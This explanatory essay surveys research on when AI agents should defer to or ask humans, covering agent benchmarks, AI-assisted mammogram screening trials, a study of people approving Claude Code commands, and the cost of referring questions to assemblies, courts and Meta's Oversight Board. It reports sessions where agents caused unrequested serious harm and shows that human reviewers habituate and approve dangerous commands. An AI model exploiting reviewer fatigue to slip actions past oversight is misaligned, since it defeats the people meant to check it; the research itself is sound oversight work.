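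In April 2026, four leading models solved 75–89% of the tasks in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* within three attempts when they had all the information, but only 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask. Scores have since risen, with Muse Wonder 1.0 at 80% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 77% on the current leaderboard. Some of the rise may come from changes in how Scale runs the test, because Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in April at 24%, is now listed at 38%.

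GLM-5.3 Flash scores 56% on this leaderboard, whose tasks agents can hardly ever solve without asking, but it asked almost nothing in Ask2Decide. A model's willingness to ask therefore seems to depend heavily on the setting. Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Dynamics*, found that instructions also affect it. Telling OpenAI's Codex that it would fail unless it asked raised its success rate from 7% to 53%, and its average number of questions from 0.5 to 4.7. The best instructions for Claude Code raised its success rate only from 3% to 15%.

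HiL-Bench tests whether agents notice gaps in their information. It can't test whether they weigh a question's value against the burden of asking it, because they have to fill every gap and asking doesn't count against them on the task. A separate score does penalise irrelevant questions, so an agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions gets only 14.5%.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues also trained a smaller model with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap and a penalty of 0.1 for every other question. The model got better at asking, and training on database tasks also helped with programming. If we ignore a bonus for finding more of the gaps, these rewards make a question worth asking whenever it has more than a one-in-four chance of being relevant, whether the task is trivial or dangerous.

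### Several agents sharing one person

Each agent in these tests had its own user. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, several agents share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. Each agent lacks one fact and can search old records for it, do work that doesn't depend on it, or ask the person. After asking, it can keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. Delays, searches, notifications and answers all carry a penalty.

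An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner than an idle one, because the person can answer while the agent works, whereas searching would take time away from that work. In one example, adding one unit of work raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%, though both agents behave optimally. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how well agents use someone's time.

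The best order for answering agents' questions depends on all the agents. Suppose agent A has an urgent task and a 75% chance of finding the fact it needs in the records. Agent B has a less urgent task and a 10% chance. With only these two, the person should answer A first. If agent C joins with no chance of finding its fact, the person should answer B first, because A will probably find its fact without help, leaving the person free to answer C. No priority score based on each task alone can give the right order in both cases.

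The proposed solution adds a penalty to each question for the delay it causes other agents. It estimates these delays by working out the best plan for every pair of tasks. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its total cost was on average 0.07% above the lowest possible and 18% below that of always asking. Compared with agents that ignored each other's delays, its total cost was 1.1% lower on these small sets and 12.1% lower on sets of 48 tasks.

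In a test with real language models, GPT-6.1 Sol agents chose suppliers without knowing the latest acceptable delivery date, and a script acted as the manager. When the manager was available a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, agents that coordinated saved an average of 11.2% compared with agents that ignored each other. The mathematical model predicted a similar saving of 9.4%, though the measured saving varied widely across the ten sets of tasks. When the manager was always available, coordination saved 2% or nothing.

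### If a committee had to answer

Simulated users usually answer at once, know exactly what they want and never tire. Even the manager in the supplier test, who makes agents wait, always gives a correct answer. Tang and colleagues compared a simulated operator with 19 people in 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, the people left out the fact that would correct it in 43% of replies, compared with 7% for the simulated operator. The people had the answers written in front of them, so the study doesn't show what happens when someone hasn't made up their mind.

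Small changes to a simulated user can reverse a result. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, checking questions against past answers raised GPT-6 Astra's reward by 11.7 points when customers revealed only what the model asked about. The same check lowered the reward by 2.5 points when customers followed the benchmark's original instructions. The exact benefits of any of these methods may therefore not carry over to another person, let alone a committee.

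Agents would also have difficulty finding the right questions to ask a collective body, because that difficulty arises before anyone answers. It would do more harm there, because mistakes would be harder to correct. Agents in Ask2Decide recovered partly by submitting a bad plan, getting a rejection and trying again. With a committee that meets every three months, two revisions would take half a year. A referendum might not help the agent revise its plan, since a "no" vote wouldn't show what was wrong with it.

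The case for coordinating questions would be stronger with a committee than with one person. If two equally urgent tasks can only wait for the same person, who is available half the time, the second task waits two extra periods on average. If they wait for a committee that is available one month in twelve, the extra wait is twelve months. Preparing the evidence for each question to a committee also takes a lot of work, which is lost if the agent later withdraws the question. In one of the single-agent examples, the agent should ask at once if the penalty for submitting a question is 1.5, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

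An agent could use regret to decide which questions not to ask. Suppose an assembly is deciding whether to ban cars from a city centre. If the same bus timetable is best either way, the agent can publish it without waiting for the vote or predicting the result, though people have to agree on what makes a timetable good.

Dong and colleagues' method would need more changes to work with a committee. It chose about eight questions per diagnosis one at a time, each based on the last reply, and a committee would probably need to receive them together. HiL-Bench is even further from a committee's work because it excludes any gap without a single clear answer, including the disputes for which someone might want a committee.

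Peer review is closer to how a collective body decides. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, used about 3,400 papers from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. A language model assessed ten aspects of each paper, such as its novelty, and the system then chose which aspects people should assess as well. It favoured those that mattered most to the final score and were most uncertain after the model's assessment. With 20–30% of the human assessments, it predicted final scores about as well as with all of them. A committee might save time by ruling on only part of a question. But Tan and colleagues treat the human assessments as the truth, so their results can't show what the system should do when the reviewers disagree.

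## Trials of people who review the cases an AI passes on

Most of the tests so far relied on simulated users or stored answers, but breast-cancer screening has produced much larger tests with real people at work. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), although fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer. If they see something suspicious, they recall the woman for more tests, and a biopsy can then show whether she has cancer. Some cancers they miss appear later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds.

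### From stored opinions to working clinics

CoDoC, a 2023 system, is close to the mathematical models of deferral. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, explain that it learns from an existing AI's confidence score, a clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case. A few hundred cases are typically enough to estimate at which scores the AI is more accurate than clinicians. CoDoC then accepts the AI's answer when the score is very low or very high, and defers to a clinician in between. On a set of British mammograms, it cut false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers. In simulations that let the AI act alone on some cases, clinicians had two thirds fewer cases to read.

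The tests of CoDoC all used historical records. The clinicians had given their opinions without it, so the tests couldn't show whether clinicians would read cases differently if they received only the uncertain ones.

The German PRAIM study tested a different AI in routine screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Two radiologists still read every scan. The AI tagged 57% of scans as normal and picked out the most suspicious 1.5% for a "safety net". If a radiologist judged one of these to be harmless, an alert marked the worrying area and prompted the radiologist to look again.

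Radiologists saw this alert on 2,233 scans and changed their assessment of 1,077. Doctors then found cancer in 204 of those women, or about one for every 11 alerts. Radiologists also caught cancers that the AI had missed, but at a much lower rate. They sent 8,032 scans that the AI had tagged as normal to a group discussion, which led to 20 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every 400 discussions.

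PRAIM wasn't randomised. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI, and some used it for the scans tagged as normal and then switched to other software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to comparable scans, which changed the AI group's recall rate from higher than the other group's (44.5 per 1,000 women against 38.4) to slightly lower. Vara, which makes the AI, employed some of the researchers.

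The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to breast cancer screening with or without AI (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). The AI scored each scan from 1 to 10, and the score determined how many radiologists read it. One radiologist read scans that scored up to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were about 7% of the total. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. The analysis covered 53,043 women screened with AI and 52,872 screened without it.

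*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the final results after two years of follow-up. In this table, sensitivity is the share of cancers found at screening rather than afterwards, and specificity is the share of healthy women correctly cleared. The PRAIM figures include the statistical correction.

| Study and measure | With AI | Without AI | Statistically significant? |
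|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM: cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.7 | 5.7 | Yes |
| PRAIM: women recalled per 1,000 | 37.4 | 38.3 | No |
| PRAIM: recalled women who had cancer | 17.9% | 14.9% | Yes |
| MASAI: cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | Yes |
| MASAI: women recalled per 1,000 | 20.9 | 19.4 | No |
| MASAI: false alarms per 1,000 women | 14.6 | 14.5 | No |
| MASAI: interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | No |
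| MASAI: sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | Yes |
| MASAI: specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | No |

The AI group in MASAI needed 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the control group's 109,692. PRAIM didn't measure the total work saved, but radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those with no tag or alert.

MASAI mainly tested whether fewer readings would lead to many more interval cancers, with the limit set at a 20% increase. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, and the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial met its target but did not prove a reduction.

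The rise in sensitivity is harder to interpret. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Screening may have caught the other extra cancers more than two years early, which could save lives, or they may never have caused harm. The same question applies to PRAIM, because more than half of the extra cancers it found were non-invasive and the increase in invasive cancers wasn't statistically significant.

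### One threshold for every radiologist

Neither PRAIM nor MASAI tested learning to defer in the full sense. Both used fixed thresholds on the AI's score and did not estimate how likely a particular radiologist was to misread a particular scan. In MASAI, a scan that scored 9 got a single reading whether the radiologist was the best or the worst of the 16 who took part. At least one person also read every scan, so the AI never cleared a woman by itself.

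Learning each radiologist's strengths would be difficult. A radiologist who reads 5,000 scans a year will see roughly 34 women with cancer. If they miss a quarter of these, the system gets fewer than ten examples a year of what they overlook, and some of those only become known two years later. CoDoC avoids this problem by treating clinicians as a group, but it then can't distinguish a strong reader from a weak one.

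The MASAI researchers considered how the AI's information would affect radiologists. Radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but the AI's marks on the image stayed hidden until the end of the reading. Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to create a "beneficial bias", making radiologists less likely to raise false alarms on low-risk scans or miss cancers on high-risk ones. They also told radiologists to recall every woman in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The radiologists recalled only 39% of these women, so they didn't just follow the score.

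### Approving commands one at a time

Programmers who use AI agents do a very different kind of review. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compared people's answers to these prompts with an automated check.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. From the published overlaps, the full results are:

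| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and Anthropic's check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone, because the testers caught just 5% of the commands that the check missed. These figures cover only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands its check stopped in this test.

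Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they blocked about 5%, while the check's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start. The drop is consistent with people ceasing to read, but it doesn't measure how far any one person's attention fell.

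Ordinary users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before starting work. Anthropic sees this as a sign that people approve prompts by habit and look at plans more carefully. That may be right, but neither figure measures how often users decide correctly. If 97% of commands are safe, users who approve 97% could be right every time, and they may reject plans more often because plans more often differ from what they wanted.

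Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making the check the default. Real users might be more careful than the testers, who weren't working on their own code and so had less to lose from a bad command and knew less about what was normal for the project.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This fits the earlier finding, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. About 62% of users had at some point avoided approval requests by turning off permission checks or clicking "don't ask again" for a type of command.

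### When asking changes the expert

The basic rule takes *q*, the expert's chance of being right, as given. Pesenti and colleagues' galaxy experiment showed that *q* can depend on the mix of cases, and the permission study suggests that it also depends on the number and form of earlier questions.

If *n* is the number of cases a reviewer gets, *e* is the share that contain an error and *q*(*n*) is the chance of catching each error, the reviewer catches

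$$n \times e \times q(n)$$

errors in total. Suppose a reviewer who gets 20 cases a day catches half of the errors, and one who gets 60 catches only 15%. If a tenth of cases contain an error, the first reviewer catches 1.0 a day on average and the second 0.9. Three times as many referrals have made the safeguard slightly weaker.

Whether an AI should refer a case can also depend on the cases still to come. Suppose a reviewer is right 95% of the time on the first ten cases and 75% of the time after that. The AI has ten cases in the morning that it would get right 90% of the time, and ten in the afternoon that it would get right only 60% of the time. If asking is free and the AI judges each case separately, it will refer all 20, and 17 will be decided correctly on average. If it keeps the morning's cases and refers only the afternoon's, the average rises to 18.5.

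FALCON, the method in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, learns to plan ahead in this way. It counts the cases already referred. Its simulated reviewers improve briefly as they warm up, then get worse as the count rises. FALCON learns by trial and error which cases to refer, within upper and lower limits on the reviewer's total workload. This table gives the average accuracy on photographs in 100 classes across all divisions of work, from the person handling every case to the AI handling every case. Each method had trained on the kind of reviewer it was tested with.

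| Simulated reviewer | Best older method | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| Stays accurate | 78.8% | 79.6% |
| Tires at a normal rate | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| Tires quickly | 67.4% | 72.4% |

FALCON's advantage was largest when reviewers tired quickly, as expected. But the simulation assumes that every case is equally tiring and that nobody recovers during a session. In another test, the researchers replaced their invented fatigue curve with one from a study of mammogram reading, in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 scans. FALCON again beat the other methods, though the reviewer's individual answers were still simulated.

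Mou and colleagues, whose system tracks an expert's accuracy over time, also ran a test on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tired during each day and recovered less towards the end of the week. They measured how well the system ranked X-rays with a given finding above those without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Taking time into account raised the average score from 0.79 to 0.84, but they had deliberately exaggerated the radiologist's decline to make the methods easier to tell apart. In their model, the expert's accuracy depends on the time and not on how many cases the system has referred, so the system can avoid a tired expert but can't plan its referrals to keep one from tiring.

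How much real radiologists tire during screening is less clear than these curves suggest. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, noted that in many repetitive visual tasks people get worse at spotting targets, or raise fewer false alarms, over time, but that little was known about radiologists. In an earlier study of more than 170,000 screening cases, Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012), in *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, found that the recall rate was 2.3% higher in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. Radiologists' behaviour therefore changes within a session, but the recall rate alone doesn't show which ten cases they read better.

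Fatigue-aware deferral also has a drawback as a safeguard. If a user has started to approve everything, a system like FALCON will respond by sending them fewer cases. That may reduce errors when the AI is accurate, but Mou and colleagues warn that handing more cases to the AI reduces human oversight when the AI is wrong. They add that an employer could use the record of experts' mistakes to monitor those experts.

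### Why radiologists did better than testers

People seem to do better with AI in screening than in approving commands, partly because the studies made different comparisons. People made the final decision in both arms of MASAI, so the trial compared radiologists who had an AI's help with radiologists who didn't, whereas Anthropic compared people with a machine.

AI also does well when researchers compare it with people in screening. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) includes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in which AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, close enough to count as non-inferior. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the scans the AI tagged as normal in PRAIM, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% above the control group's, compared with 17.6% when people read them all.

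The people themselves still performed very differently. Radiologists without AI found 74% of cancers, whereas the testers refused 14% of the dangerous commands. Rarity can't fully explain the difference, because cancers are rare too. Reading scans is a radiologist's job, and 11 of the 16 in MASAI read more than 5,000 a year, while a permission prompt interrupts someone who is trying to do something else.

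Radiologists also find out whether the women they recalled had cancer, whereas someone who wrongly approves a command may never learn of the mistake. In MASAI, the increase in detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have improved with practice and come to trust the AI more after seeing it proved right. The AI in MASAI also told radiologists which scans deserved extra attention, while the dangerous command was one more prompt in a long series. No study varied these factors separately, so it isn't clear which of them matter most.

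### Fewer questions, put to a group

A citizens' assembly that hears three questions a year won't stop reviewing them carefully, as a person might by the fiftieth permission prompt. Its questions would look more like plans than permission prompts, and it would have time to study each one and could realistically reject it. An AI that chose its questions well, or had to wait in a queue to ask them, would be pushed towards this kind of consultation anyway.

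German breast screening already refers some cases to a group. If either of the two radiologists who read a scan finds it suspicious, at least three radiologists discuss it in a consensus conference. In PRAIM, 12% of scans reached this stage, and the conferences recalled about 36% of the women whose scans were discussed, dismissing most of the suspicions that individuals had raised. PRAIM didn't test whether those dismissals were right more often than one radiologist's second look would have been. These groups also consist of specialists who meet regularly, so the results may not extend to other collective bodies.

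Members of a citizens' assembly would have less practice than the radiologists in MASAI. If more experience with the AI did help those radiologists, people who serve once would miss that benefit. Meeting rarely also doesn't prevent fatigue within a meeting. If members vote on 50 recommendations in one afternoon, they may give the last few little more thought than users give a late permission prompt.

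The risk score in MASAI was meant to change how radiologists read mammograms, and biopsies and two years of follow-up could show whether it helped. A briefing written by an AI could sway an assembly just as strongly, but no comparable test could show whether the assembly decided correctly. Organisers could at least use Anthropic's method to test the members' attention. They could put a deliberate factual error in the briefing, see whether anyone notices, and correct it before the vote.

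## Records of what collective decisions cost and how long they take

The earlier examples used invented query costs for assemblies and courts. Official records provide real figures, but courts and boards usually publish a yearly budget rather than a price per question, so some of the prices below are one published number divided by another.

### Citizens' assemblies

Organisers of citizens' assemblies often begin by sending thousands of invitations. They then draw a random panel from the people who accept, matching the population on features such as age, gender and education (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025, *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*). Trained facilitators lead the discussions, and the members' recommendations go to a government or parliament.

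The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had counted six full citizens' assemblies by October 2019. Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes* reports that they had 90 members on average, who met for 18.8 days over 47 weeks. Her *Key trends* puts the average cost at €1.82 million, but that average covers very few cases, because Ireland held some of the six and its spending isn't in the cost data. A citizens' jury is a smaller version, in which about 34 people meet for about four days over five weeks, and it costs about €67,000. Chwalisz found that about half of all such processes needed at least 12 weeks of preparation before the first meeting, so even a jury can easily take four months.

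Ireland has used citizens' assemblies more than most countries. Its parliament, the Oireachtas, agreed in early 2023 to set one up on illegal drugs. The Citizens' Assembly on Drugs Use had 99 members of the public and an independent chair. It met six times between April and October 2023, submitted its report in December and published it in January 2024. The assembly cost €1.64 million, including €0.63 million in staff pay, according to the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 3* (2025).

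Parliament passed the report's 36 recommendations to a special committee. In April 2024, a minister promised a government response once that committee had finished (Oireachtas, 2024). A year after the assembly first met, Ireland had its advice but no decision on it, so an AI that needed permission to act would still have been waiting.

An earlier Irish assembly (2016 to 2018) considered five questions in turn. *‘Systematizing’ constitutional deliberation* (Farrell, Suiter and Harris, 2018) records how many days the assembly spent on each question and what the government had done about it by October 2018. The cost column divides the assembly's total cost of €2.05 million in proportion to those days.

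| Question | Days of meetings | Share of the cost | Government response by October 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 9.5 | €970,000 | Referendum held and passed |
| Ageing population | 4 | €410,000 | None |
| Climate change | 4 | €410,000 | Parliamentary committee set up |
| How to hold referendums | 1.5 | €150,000 | None |
| Fixed-term parliaments | 1 | €100,000 | None |

Putting a question to an existing assembly can cost much less than setting up a new one. But the abortion question took seven months from the first meeting to the report, and another eleven months to reach a referendum.

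Even the total is uncertain. Yearly figures in Oireachtas (2019) add up to €2.36 million for the same assembly, while a breakdown in Oireachtas (2022) comes to €1.51 million. The lower figure has no line for civil servants' pay, which accounts for much of the gap between it and the €2.05 million. Comparisons of assemblies across countries are likely to show differences of this size from bookkeeping alone.

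### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, funds the Oversight Board, a group of outside experts who review the company's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Users can appeal to the board after Meta's final decision, and Meta can refer difficult cases itself. A committee selects a few cases, a panel deliberates, and the full board approves the result. An older guide from the board describes five-member panels and two weeks of public comments. Meta must follow the board's ruling on the post. The board can also recommend changes to the rules, which Meta can reject, but it must respond publicly within 60 days.

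The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) reports 558,235 appeals in 2024, eight of them referred by Meta, and 65 decisions, or about one decision for every 8,600 appeals. Thirty-two of the decisions were standard decisions with a full review, and two were expedited.

The other 31, nearly half of the decided cases, were summary decisions, which the board issues when Meta changes its mind after learning that the board has picked a case. The prospect of a review was enough to make Meta correct itself, a benefit of asking that the value-of-information formula leaves out. An AI that rechecked its work before each referral might get some of the same benefit without involving anyone else.

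The Oversight Board's *Rulebook for Case Review* (2024) sets a target of 90 days from the appeal or referral for a standard case. In urgent situations, Meta can ask for expedited review, and the board's co-chairs accept or reject the request. The expedited track is designed to produce a ruling in as little as 48 hours and at most 30 days. A 48-hour ruling leaves no time for two weeks of public comments.

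In 2024 Meta committed at least $30 million a year for three years to its Oversight Board, according to Reuters, as cited in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026). Dividing $30 million by the board's 65 decisions gives about $460,000 per decision, or about $880,000 if only the 34 standard and expedited decisions count. These figures are rough because the board's own report describes the $30 million as a single contribution, and the money also pays for white papers and policy advice.

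The board's future is also in doubt. Carozza's *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* announced funding through 2028, but Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reports that Meta cut the funding significantly in 2026, has signalled further cuts and may stop paying after 2028. Its sources also say that Meta has been referring fewer cases. An expert whose budget depends on the system it reviews may therefore be unavailable the next time the system needs to defer.

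### Preliminary references: a court that must ask

European courts have used something close to a deferral rule for decades. When a national court needs to know what a provision of EU law means, it can pause its case and send the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The parties, the EU's member states and the European Commission can submit their views. A chamber of judges then rules on what the law means. The national court defers to the Court of Justice only on that question, and it applies the ruling to the facts and decides the rest of the case itself.

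Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets any national court refer a question of EU law to the Court of Justice, and requires it to do so if nobody can appeal its decisions. In *CILFIT* (1982), the Court of Justice allowed three exceptions to this requirement: the answer would not affect the outcome of the case, the Court has already answered the question, or the right answer is so obvious that it leaves no room for reasonable doubt.

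The first exception reflects the value of information, since an answer that can't change the decision is worth nothing. The third follows from the basic rule, $p < q - c/L$. The Court of Justice's rulings on EU law are final, so *q* is effectively 1. If the query cost is treated as zero, the rule becomes "ask unless you are certain", which is very nearly what *CILFIT* requires. The duty applies regardless of how long the answer takes or how little is at stake.

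It also depends on national judges knowing how certain they should be, because overconfident judges would refer too few questions. *CILFIT* therefore requires them to be convinced that the answer would be equally obvious to the courts of other member states and to the Court of Justice, and to bear in mind that the law exists in several languages. Since *Consorzio Italian Management* (2021), a final court that declines to refer must also explain which exception applies. Deferral systems have no close equivalent, though a designer could require an AI to record why it thought a question was clear enough to decide without asking people.

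National courts seem to refer questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union at very different rates. Its *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice* lists 425 references from Germany between 2021 and 2025, 360 from Italy and 107 from France. Some of the difference reflects which disputes happened to arise. Half of Italy's 110 references in 2025 arrived in February, and Gaudissart, in the same report, links Italy's high total largely to a wave of migrants' lawsuits that depended on the meaning of a "safe country of origin". One ruling can settle many such cases, so counting references overstates the number of separate questions.

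In 2025 the Court took 16.9 months on average to answer a reference, and the average has stayed between 16.7 and 17.3 months since 2021. The backlog explains the wait well, since the Court closed 561 references in 2025 and had 772 pending at year's end, about 16.5 months of work at that pace.

An urgent procedure cuts the wait to 3.4 months. It covers fields such as asylum, criminal justice and child custody, where someone may be in detention or a child may be separated from a parent. National courts requested it 32 times in 2025, and the Court granted four requests and refused 11. Most of the others lapsed because the case ended or the national court withdrew them. A separate expedited procedure took 7.4 months.

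Since October 2024 the Court has also tried to add capacity by passing references in six technical areas, including VAT and air passengers' rights, to the General Court. It transferred 65 references in 2025. This is deferral to several experts, with a fixed rule, based on subject area, for choosing between them.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives a budget of €537 million, 2,302 staff and 2,301 resolved cases for the two courts together, or about €233,000 per case. This average may not fit references from national courts well, because each reference must be translated for governments across the EU. The national court pays none of this cost and the Court charges no fee, but the litigants bear the delay and pay their own lawyers.

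### Certified questions: a court that may guess

Federal courts in the United States face a similar problem but have more freedom in how they handle it. Since *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), a federal court hearing a dispute between citizens of different states has usually had to apply state law. If the state's highest court has never settled the point, the federal judges can predict what it would say or, in almost every state, certify the question, which means pausing the case and asking that court. The US Supreme Court left this choice to the judges' discretion in *Lehman Brothers v. Schein* (1974), and the state court can decline to answer.

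A Louisiana lawsuit shows both routes. At a protest in Baton Rouge in 2016, an unknown person threw a hard object that badly injured a police officer, who sued DeRay Mckesson, an organiser of the protest. A federal appeals court predicted that Louisiana law would allow a negligence claim. In November 2020 the US Supreme Court threw out that ruling and told the appeals court that it should have asked Louisiana's supreme court first. If the state court had said no, the case would have ended without a ruling on whether the US Constitution's protection of free speech covered Mckesson.

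The appeals court certified the question to the Louisiana Supreme Court in June 2021. Nine months later, that court replied that state law did allow the claim, as the federal judges had predicted. Asking could still have been worthwhile, since a different answer would have avoided a hard constitutional question.

In a 1992 law review article, the federal appeals judge Dolores Sloviter described several of federal judges' predictions about state law that state courts later rejected. Such a list can't give an error rate, because state courts never rule on many of the points that federal judges have tried to predict.

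The two systems differ mainly in who bears the risk of error. If a final court in Europe guesses wrong, the same EU law can mean different things in different countries, and no appeal can correct the error. The European rule is meant to prevent this, even though it means a long wait. When an American federal court guesses wrong about state law, its decision binds the parties, but the state's courts are free to ignore it in the next case. Guessing is more defensible when the real decision-maker can easily correct the guess later.

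### When AI companies asked the public

AI companies have put questions about their models' behaviour to groups of ordinary people, using much cheaper methods than an assembly. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), run by Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, about 1,000 Americans voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes, or about 35 each, which is minutes of work rather than days.

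Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a set of principles that overlapped with its own by about half. It then trained one small model on each set. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test than the other model and was about as capable. This work was an experiment, but Anthropic later included one principle, on respect for disability rights, in the constitution of the Claude 3 models.

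OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to sensitive prompts. The company compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and found that the two mostly agreed. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes and adopted some of them. It did not adopt others, including a proposal to let its models write political content tailored to particular groups, because of the risk of large-scale political targeting.

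Both exercises were queries, because each company decided what to do with the answers. They collected opinions without the weeks of evidence and discussion that make an assembly slow. That may be enough to find places where a company's rules differ from what people want. But the answers were first reactions, and people who had studied the same questions for a weekend might have answered differently.

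### How large the stakes must be

This table collects the figures. The last column gives the smallest loss from a wrong decision that would justify one query, assuming, as in the earlier worked example, that the AI is right 80% of the time and the collective body 95%.

| Procedure | Cost per question | Time to an answer | Who decides | Output | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' jury (OECD average) | €67,000 | 5 weeks, plus preparation | 34 residents | 115 counted by 2019 | €0.44 million |
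| EU preliminary reference | €233,000 | 16.9 months (urgent: 3.4) | Usually 3 or 5 judges | 561 closed in 2025 | €1.6 million |
| Oversight Board | $460,000 | 90-day target (expedited: 30) | A panel, then the full board | 65 decisions in 2024 | $3.1 million |
| Irish assembly on drugs | €1.64 million | 9 months to the published report | 99 residents and a chair | 5 Irish assemblies since 2016 | €10.9 million |
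| Citizens' assembly (OECD average) | €1.82 million | 47 weeks, plus preparation | 90 residents | 6 counted by 2019 | €12.2 million |

The calculation is the basic rule rearranged. Asking pays when

$$L > \frac{c}{q-p},$$

and here $q-p$ is 0.15. Nobody has measured *q* for any of these bodies, and the result is very sensitive to it. If the assembly on drugs were right only 85% of the time, the break-even loss would triple to €33 million. If it were no more accurate than the AI, no stakes would be high enough.

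The harm from waiting for a decision can easily exceed the money spent on making it. A reference to the Court of Justice costs €233,000 and takes 16.9 months, so delay becomes the larger cost if it does more than about €14,000 of harm a month. If it does €100,000 of harm a month, the total cost is €1.9 million, and the break-even loss rises from €1.6 million to nearly €13 million. The urgent procedure would reduce the break-even loss to about €4 million.

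Reusing an assembly's verdict lowers the cost per case. Suppose the verdict of a €1.64 million assembly becomes a rule that an AI applies to a million similar cases. The assembly then costs €1.64 per case, and is worthwhile if an error in each case does more than about €11 of harm. Few single decisions by an AI would justify an assembly, but a policy that covers many of them might. The Oversight Board already works partly in this way. After it advised Meta to loosen its rule on the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", the Board's staff measured a 19.5% rise in the daily number of widely viewed posts containing the word.

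All these prices are averages, and they leave out the delay that each extra question adds to the queue.

### What the budgets leave out

The members of the 2016–18 Irish assembly received expenses but no pay. Multiplying attendance by the length of each meeting gives about 1,640 days of their time, not counting travel and reading. Valued at €150 a day, this time would add about €250,000, or 12%, to the assembly's cost. The 12,200 public submissions on abortion also took time.

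That unpaid time affects who takes part. Between 73 and 92 of the 99 members attended each weekend, and the organisers had to recruit 152 people in all to keep the seats filled. Farrell and colleagues think the lack of payment was an important reason. Assos and colleagues found, in data from 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada, that dropout was higher among young people, racial minorities, people with the least education and people in less permanent housing. Organisers can pay substitutes to stand by, but that raises the cost.

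Filling seats too quickly can make a collective decision less reliable. In early 2018 the Irish organisers discovered that seven new members had not been properly selected at random. Several votes that weekend had been close, so their results became uncertain.

The budgets also leave out the main reason many people would give for holding an assembly, which is that the public may accept a decision more readily if people like them took part in it. The break-even figures count only gains in accuracy. If *G* is the value of that acceptance, holding an assembly is worthwhile when $L(q-p) + G > c$, so a large enough *G* can justify an assembly that is no more accurate than the AI. If that were true of the Irish assembly on drugs, *G* would have to be worth about 30 cents to each of the country's roughly five million residents.

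That is a low bar, but *G* can also be negative, because people who give up weekends and then hear nothing may trust the process less than if nobody had asked them. Members of the 2016–18 assembly regularly told interviewers they worried about whether the government would follow through, and by October 2018 it hadn't reacted to three of their five reports.

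## Polls and citizens' assemblies compared with public votes

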